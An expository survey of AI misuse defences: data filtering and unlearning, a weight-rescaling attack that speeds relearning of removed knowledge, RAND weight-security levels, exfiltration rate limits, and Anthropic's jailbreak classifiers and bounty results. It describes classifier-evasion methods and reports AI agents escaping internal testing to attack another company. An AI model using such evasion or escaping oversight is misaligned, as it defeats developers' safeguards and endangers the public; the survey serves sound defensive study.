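Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

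Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest model size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew, which is discouraging for its use on much larger models.

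A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions only slightly more often. It may have learned to treat unfamiliar words as a reason to refuse. The model with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

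### Recovery time and the October 2026 challenge

All these comparisons rest on recovery time, meaning how much fine-tuning an attacker needs before the model regains a chosen level of ability. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as:

*τ* = the smallest *t* for which *L*(*θₜ*) ≤ *ε*

Here *θₜ* stands for the weights after *t* steps, *L* for the model's average error on the attacker's data, and *ε* for the error at which the attack counts as a success. The definition applies to one particular attack, so a different data set, step size or threshold gives a different recovery time for the same model. Researchers also have no agreed unit for recovery time, as Casper and colleagues note, and may count steps, tokens, computation or effort.

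Rosati and colleagues proved that removing all information about a subject from a model doesn't guarantee a long recovery time. In one of their examples, the task is to repeat an input that is either +1 or −1. The model multiplies the input by a single weight *a*, which starts at 0, so its answer is always 0 and contains no information about the right one. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)². A fine-tuning step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, which makes the model perfect, so its recovery time is one step.

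A model can also retain all the information while its outputs hardly show it. Suppose a one-weight model trains once on a harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and then 50 times on harmless examples, whose answer is 0. With a step size of 0.1, its answer ends up at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The sign of the weight still gives the harmful answer exactly, although anyone testing the model's outputs would think it had forgotten.

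The second part of the argument is that two sets of weights can give the same answers but learn at different speeds. A model that multiplies its input by two weights, *p* and *q*, gives the same answers with *p* = 1 and *q* = 1 as with *p* = 10 and *q* = 0.1. But a small fine-tuning step changes the product *pq* by an amount proportional to *p*² + *q*², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second version learns about 50 times faster at the same step size. Large language models contain many such pairs of weights, so an attacker can speed up fine-tuning by multiplying one set by a number *α* and dividing the other by it. This takes a single pass through the weights file, needs no data and leaves every answer unchanged.

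Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the published Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the most strictly filtered. They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on 1,172 of the biology test's questions and held out 100 others to test what it had learned beyond its training examples. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | *α* | Score on training questions | Score on held-back questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
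|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the hazardous text, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues concluded that the original result was an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model, and that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect".

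### How far the challenge succeeds

The mathematical part is correct, and it counts against some claims made for filtering. Stephen Casper, a co-first author on *Deep Ignorance*, went too far when he said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A model trained on English text and ordinary biology has a good basis for learning more biology. But the proof only rules out a guarantee based on missing information alone, and the case for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* rested on the measured results of attacks.

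The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one its authors drew. On the held-back questions, which are the better sign of real knowledge, rescaling reduced the gap between the models from 14.7 points to 6. Over three runs, the remaining gap could be chance or a real benefit of filtering. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker who can speed up the filtered model can try to speed up the unfiltered one too, but the experiment only slowed the unfiltered one down. A fair comparison would give each model its fastest scaling, and Rosati and colleagues themselves say a guarantee has to survive that.

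The attack was also very different from the original. It trained the models on quiz questions in the same format as the test, and it used the full set of biology questions, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The unscaled filtered model reached 45.3%, so its apparent recovery may come partly from learning to guess well. The exact relation between scaling and speed holds for the simplest kind of fine-tuning, which uses a fixed step size. Methods that adapt the step size for each weight need their own analysis.

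Another of their experiments may be more troubling for filtering. They taught a very small language model to sort news articles by topic, then scrubbed two of the topics from it with a method resembling RMU. The scrubbed model needed 252 steps on average to relearn them, while a copy that had never been taught to sort articles needed only 75 to learn them. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught copy was also much worse at the remaining topics. Still, the result fits the theory that not knowing something and being slow to learn it are separate properties. In a single run, rescaling cut the scrubbed model's recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

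Any published recovery time is only an upper limit on the time a skilled attacker would need. Testers should search over scalings and step sizes before they report one, much as they search over jailbreaks. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, but they object to treating the absence of information as proof.

O'Brien and colleagues did not rely on the number of training steps as a barrier. They wrote that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can easily run more. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining the data is a more promising obstacle. Judging by the cost of the WMDP material, O'Brien and colleagues think good training data on a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That could use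 up the whole $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

Rescaling doesn't supply missing facts, and the attacker in the October experiment started with more than a thousand questions and their answers. However, a real attacker might collect answers from a hosted model that still has the knowledge. As with refusals, only one attacker has to do this. Nobody has yet measured how much dangerous data an attacker would need, or how good the data would have to be.

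### Making knowledge harder to relearn

If a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still learn it quickly, a developer can try to make that learning slower. Two methods from late 2026 are designed to do this.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets the training signal. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to a gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. In many models, part of this signal has to pass through gates that apply the function *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The function's slope is 0.5 at *x* = 0, which lets the signal through, but about −0.0004 at *x* = −10, which blocks almost all of it.

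The researchers first fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material and note which gates respond most. They then train the original model so that forbidden text drives those gates far into the negative range. Other terms in the training objective suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

They tested this on Zephyr, with different documents for the defence and the attack. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, the sealed model scored 34.1% on the WMDP biology questions and 30.2% on cybersecurity, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for an undefended model. But a model treated with RMU scored 34.8% and 32.5% under the same attack, which lasted only 150 steps. Since RMU fails quickly in other tests, an attack that doesn't break it is probably too weak to be a good test of sealing.

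A second experiment tested whether sealing could stop models from learning facts about invented authors. It helped on several small models, but not on the largest, with 9 billion weights, when attacker and defender used different facts. After five rounds of training, the sealed version of that model scored 92.9% and the undefended one 90.9%. The seal is also incomplete. On a model with 2 billion weights, it reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by only about a quarter for forbidden text, and by 11% for ordinary text.

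In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during training. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it then took to train each model to match an unfiltered one.

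| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi chose the step size that worked best against each defence, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same step size for all of them. They did not rescale the weights.

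The 2.09 million tokens are still very little, about 0.01% of the tokens the model was trained on. DETER's advantage also depends on the measure, as it had no lead over token removal on medical exam questions by the end of the longest attacks. DETER also modestly reduced the model's general and biological knowledge, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

The table also shows that recovery times differ widely between studies. Document filtering was undone after about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* were still resisting after 305 million. The studies used different models and subjects, and also different criteria for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of such papers long before it learns the facts. Even studies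 with the same criterion disagree. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that token removal takes nearly nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment it took about twice as many.

### Knowledge that scientists also need

Any method that removes dangerous knowledge has to separate it from harmless knowledge in the same field. RMU did this badly, since Zephyr kept its general biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security, which students need as much as attackers do. One reason is that the text used to protect ordinary abilities came from Wikipedia at large, so the method could not distinguish basic virology from the dangerous kind. Li, Pan and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

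Better classifiers would reduce the amount of harmless text that filters remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strict filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the final training phase, while a more lenient filter that used the classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents removed by the strict filter as harmless. But a classifier can't help when the same paragraph is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, since a person who repairs a flaw in a program usually has to understand how someone would exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap as an open problem.

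Filtering also works better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a technical task, but can be rude or compliant without special knowledge. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more infectious, but a developer would still need other means to stop it from trying to help.

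A provider of a hosted model can avoid some of the damage by giving users different levels of access. Li, Pan and colleagues propose giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. With a filtered model, the provider could instead keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would make use of what is otherwise a weakness of filtered models, that they can still use dangerous information in text supplied to them. Neither arrangement is possible with an open-weight model, because every user downloads the same weights.

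If the provider relies on a filtered model and a database, someone who steals the model's weights would also have to steal the database to get the dangerous knowledge. If the provider instead keeps an unrestricted model for approved users, the weights on its servers still contain that knowledge, so stealing them would be enough.

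## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Access controls and refusals protect a hosted model only as long as nobody steals its weights. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced new protections against such theft. They are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which also restricts what customers can do with a model.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company adopted the AI Safety Level 3 standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold set earlier. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, whose effectiveness depends on which attackers they have to stop.

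### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced a widely used scale of five classes of attacker, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts in national security, information security and AI. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks on out-of-date software, bribery and armed break-ins, and the experts estimated how feasible each one is for each class of attacker.

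Each class of attacker also has a matching security level, which a system reaches when it can probably stop that class. RAND generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it counters.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, software updates within two weeks |
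| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for staff, tests by an outside firm |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, restricted ways to use them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, hardware that limits outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
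| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or purpose-built secure hardware, nobody ever alone with the system, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company has to treat that as a failure of the whole system.

The levels avoid the averaging that spoiled many nuclear scores. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and RAND warns that spending more on defences against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Good defences around the main copy of the weights won't help if an engineer has left a spare copy on a poorly protected server.

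But the levels, like the nuclear scores, depend on expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some believed that the measures in level 3 would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

### The attackers outside ASL-3

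Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard is not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on unknown software flaws. This makes ASL-3 roughly comparable to RAND's security level 3.

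The standard was weaker than RAND's level 3 on insiders, however. It covered only "basic" insider risk, which Anthropic defined by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights. An engineer who has such access, or can request it temporarily, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and was out of scope. Level 3 includes disgruntled employees, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

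Anthropic left states out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a country that already has weapons scientists. But a government that steals the weights may pass them to an ally or have them stolen in turn. A criminal group that could not have broken into Anthropic might then get the weights from someone with weaker security.

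### Fewer people, two approvals and sealed hardware

Many protections limit how many people and machines can reach the weights. At RAND's level 3, the weights are stored in a few central places and researchers cannot freely copy them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits its output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

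Most people who use the weights don't need to read them. A researcher, for example, can send the model text and receive text back. The software between users and the weights has to be very restrictive, since a function that returns any single weight on request would let someone rebuild the whole file by calling it repeatedly. These restrictions make research harder, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give users full access to the weights.

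Anthropic also requires two people for any access to the weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A hacker who takes over one employee's account still lacks the approval. Someone who takes over several accounts could approve their own request, so at level 4 RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the software around the weights. This gives other staff time to notice and block a malicious change.

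Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that computer can then copy them. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a sealed area inside the processor, which generates the encryption key and never releases it. The sealed area runs only software that auditors have checked and signed. This software decrypts the weights, calculates an answer and sends out only that answer.

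RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, and RAND placed it at level 4. In 2024 the versions available for AI chips were still immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware.

### Slowing down the copying

Anthropic singled out one control as more specific to model weights: a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The largest models take up a terabyte or more, and the text they produce is tiny in comparison, so a limit can slow a thief more than it slows ordinary users.

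A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If the connection carries 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, sending the whole file takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

The limit stretches the theft over nine days, which gives the security team time to notice the unusual traffic and cut the connection. TOPS describes slow diversion of nuclear material as an advantage for the same reason.

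A thief can save time by compressing the weights or sending only some of them. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently. Many models consist of separate parts, only some of which are used for any given input, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The table shows how long each version would take to send over two connections, and under a cap of 50 gigabytes a year.

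| What the thief sends | Size | 10 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 50 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 2.3 days | 33 minutes | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 62.5 GB | 14 hours | 8 minutes | 15 months |

Even nine days may not be long enough to notice a theft. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and a patient one can send data slowly enough to look like normal traffic. RAND therefore recommends capping the yearly total. At level 4, the hardware should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size each year, which for a terabyte is the 50 gigabytes in the last column. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of the file's size. That would reduce the cap to 5 gigabytes a year,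 and even the smallest version in the table would take more than 12 years to send out.

Such a cap is hard to reconcile with a popular product, because 50 gigabytes a year is about 260 words a second across all users, at six characters a word. A provider could run many separate installations, each with its own cap, but a thief might then take a different part of the weights from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

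Anthropic gave no figure for its own limit and called the control preliminary. It expected that getting the weights out before being noticed would become very difficult for an intruder, but only "over time".

A company that limits how much data each researcher can take out also has to monitor the total. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, and at that rate one person would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. But someone using all 50 accounts, RAND's suggested maximum, could remove a 4-bit version of the weights in five months.

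Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Developers also sometimes have to copy the full weights file, for example when they open a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy.

Some rivals can copy a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the companies extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Because they can get the answers through the ordinary service, the provider has to rely mainly on access controls to prevent distillation. A rival might also steal the methods behind a model. RAND concluded in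 a later study that these are far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### Where developers stood in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). At that level a company can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop a government's skilled hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3.

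Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint, because an outsider can't easily check who approves access to the weights or how fast data can leave. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in a risk report in August. According to Faisal, Anthropic said there that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no other frontier developer's was either. It also placed sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks out of scope.

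Anthropic's policy recommends stricter security for the industry than ASL-3 required of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the third version of the policy recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. It also extends Anthropic's own security requirements to insider threats, though the August report suggests that this does not yet cover sophisticated insider threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the recommendations to industry separate from the company's own roadmap.

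Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a list of goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security, and Anthropic accepted that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. By April 2026 Anthropic had begun two such projects. It removed some details from the public version of the roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

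Outsiders check some of this work. Auditors suggested important improvements to the original design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic holds certificates such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such certificates are weak evidence that a company could withstand an attack by a state. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

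Level 5 is still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements for data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of weight-security technology in general as "medium", meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice.

In 2024 RAND knew of only one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. This short public record is poor evidence that theft is rare, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

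### When the intruder is an AI agent

The attackers in RAND's classes and Anthropic's list are people, but AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also attacked a company. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried it out.

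The models had escaped from OpenAI's internal testing, so they started inside the organisation, where many of the defences against outsiders do not apply. They targeted another company, but a model that can escape a test might also reach the servers that hold the weights.

An agent of this kind has some of an insider's access, but several of the usual precautions against insiders don't work on it. A background check would reveal nothing, and the threat of prosecution wouldn't deter it. Colleagues are also less likely to notice warning signs than they would be with a human insider. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

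Two-party approval is weaker if one or both parties are AI models. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes to its code, especially in less sensitive files. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, both may make the same mistake or share a tendency to bypass restrictions. A developer would be wise to require approval from two humans for anything that could expose the weights.

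The limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or an agent is sending it. RAND's level 4 also includes a test that suits this threat. Inside the protected system, the company runs software that tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet, and the security team checks that it fails. A developer could run the same test with a capable agent, which would look for ways out that a fixed program would miss.

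### Why one theft is enough

A provider can retrain a classifier that someone has bypassed, but it can't patch or recall a stolen copy of the weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights, but may be able to infer it from the stolen file.

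Even a small yearly risk of theft matters because it accumulates. If the chance of a successful theft is 5% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% after three years and 40% after ten. Weights need protection only while the model is more dangerous than those anyone can download. The later years may therefore matter less, because an equally capable model might be freely available by then.

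Weight security stops protecting a model as soon as the developer publishes the weights. RAND leaves open-weight models out of its scale because securing particular copies of a file has no value when anyone can download it. An assessor should give an open-weight model no credit for weight security, however well the developer guards its own servers.

Barnett and colleagues list one idea that could change this, which is to make a model run only on specific hardware. Someone who stole or downloaded the file could not easily use it without that hardware. The protection would then be an intrinsic barrier, because it would stay with the weights. They rated its readiness as low, their category for technologies without a working prototype.

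## Controlling who can use a hosted model and for what

Access controls apply to people who use a model by sending requests to the provider's servers, whereas weight security keeps people from stealing the model's weights.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. If the provider has a full set of controls, the request goes through six steps:

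1. The user signs in. The provider may know only an email address, or it may have checked the user's identity and employer.
2. A classifier scores the request, and the system blocks it if the score is too high.
3. The model answers or refuses, depending on its refusal training.
4. A classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and the system can cut it off partway.
5. The provider reviews the account's activity over time, looking for patterns that no single request would show.
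6. If the pattern suggests misuse, the provider limits or suspends the account.

All of these except the refusal training are extrinsic, so they are worth as much as the provider's effort to run them.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers for requests and answers. The company started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the harmless categories included explaining high-school chemistry, and the harmful ones included purifying restricted chemicals.

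A model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and another model invented new attacks. The researchers added ordinary requests and answers so that the classifiers would not learn to block everything, then fine-tuned language models on all the examples. Anthropic can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

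The answer classifier has to decide before the answer is complete, because users see the text as the model writes it. At each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises the sum of these errors over all positions *t*, along with a term for predicting the next token:

error at *t* = −*y* log *pₜ* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *pₜ*)

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *pₜ* is the estimate after *t* tokens. An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total if the answer is harmful and 2.30 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes raise the total sharply.

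Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (the range is about 3,200 to 7,400). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One had seemed to, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

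The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic's better-known figures come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and was tested with automated attacks instead of human attackers. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the later version resists jailbreaks.

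Sharma and colleagues argued that even partial protection matters, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a novice needed detailed answers at ten steps and had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice gets only one try at each. Someone who can rephrase a question and ask again has much better odds, unless the provider notices the repeated attempts.

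### The 2026 version

Further testing found two weaknesses in these classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that examined only the answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's capability.

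Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request that prompted it. This makes code words easier to spot. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old system, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only the suspicious exchanges.

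Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. The probe uses the activations that the protected model calculates anyway. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score to a probability of harm:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

For a model with 27 billion weights, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cut off a harmless answer. In use, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

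The probe is an extrinsic barrier even though it depends on the model's internal calculations. Its weights are separate from the model's, so someone who had stolen the model could run it without the probe.

The table compares the four systems. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

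| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

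The final system clearly saves computing power. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts of serious weaknesses are so small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

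Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of attacks. The bounty hunters also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who does it.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure for the first generation is 0.073%, which would make the drop only about a third. The average also doesn't show which users get the refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for others, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A toxicologist may therefore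 have answers blocked every week even if most customers never do.

### Why the content of an answer is not enough

A more accurate classifier might refuse fewer of the toxicologist's requests, but Wybitul argues that it can't eliminate those refusals entirely. Many requests are in a grey zone, where the same answer is harmless if given to one person and dangerous if given to another. A system that judges only the content has to treat both people alike.

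Suppose 10,000 people ask the question about surface proteins and ten of them mean harm. The provider can answer everyone, including those ten, or refuse everyone, including the 9,990 with good reasons for asking. A better classifier doesn't change these numbers, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

Users can explain why they are asking, and models take this into account. But an attacker can claim to be a vaccine researcher as easily as a real one can. An attacker can also split a harmful question into several technical ones that each look routine, and the question about surface proteins could be one of them.

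Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials, which are harder to fake than what they say in the conversation. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release it only if the user had the right credentials. Most categories would require none. For high-risk ones, a user would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. When the classifier was unsure, the system would release the answer and log it for review. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

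In the example, suppose 60% of the legitimate users and one of the ten attackers can prove their affiliation. The system then serves 5,994 legitimate users and one attacker. That is much better than either of the earlier options, although 3,996 legitimate users still have no access.

The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and its title is an overstatement. A credential verifies identity but not intent, so a malicious employee of a real laboratory would pass the check. The high-risk category also has to be wide to catch harmful questions that someone has broken into routine pieces. Wybitul suggests including everything in advanced cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks, which would require many students to prove who they are. A provider can instead review a long series of questions from the same account, which may reveal a purpose that no single question does, even if the provider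 knows nothing else about the user.

### Trusted access in 2026

OpenAI now runs such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 responded to requests for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The model declined an ordinary user's request and offered defensive help instead, but wrote the demonstration for an approved user. It still declined to try the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, agreed to do so. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

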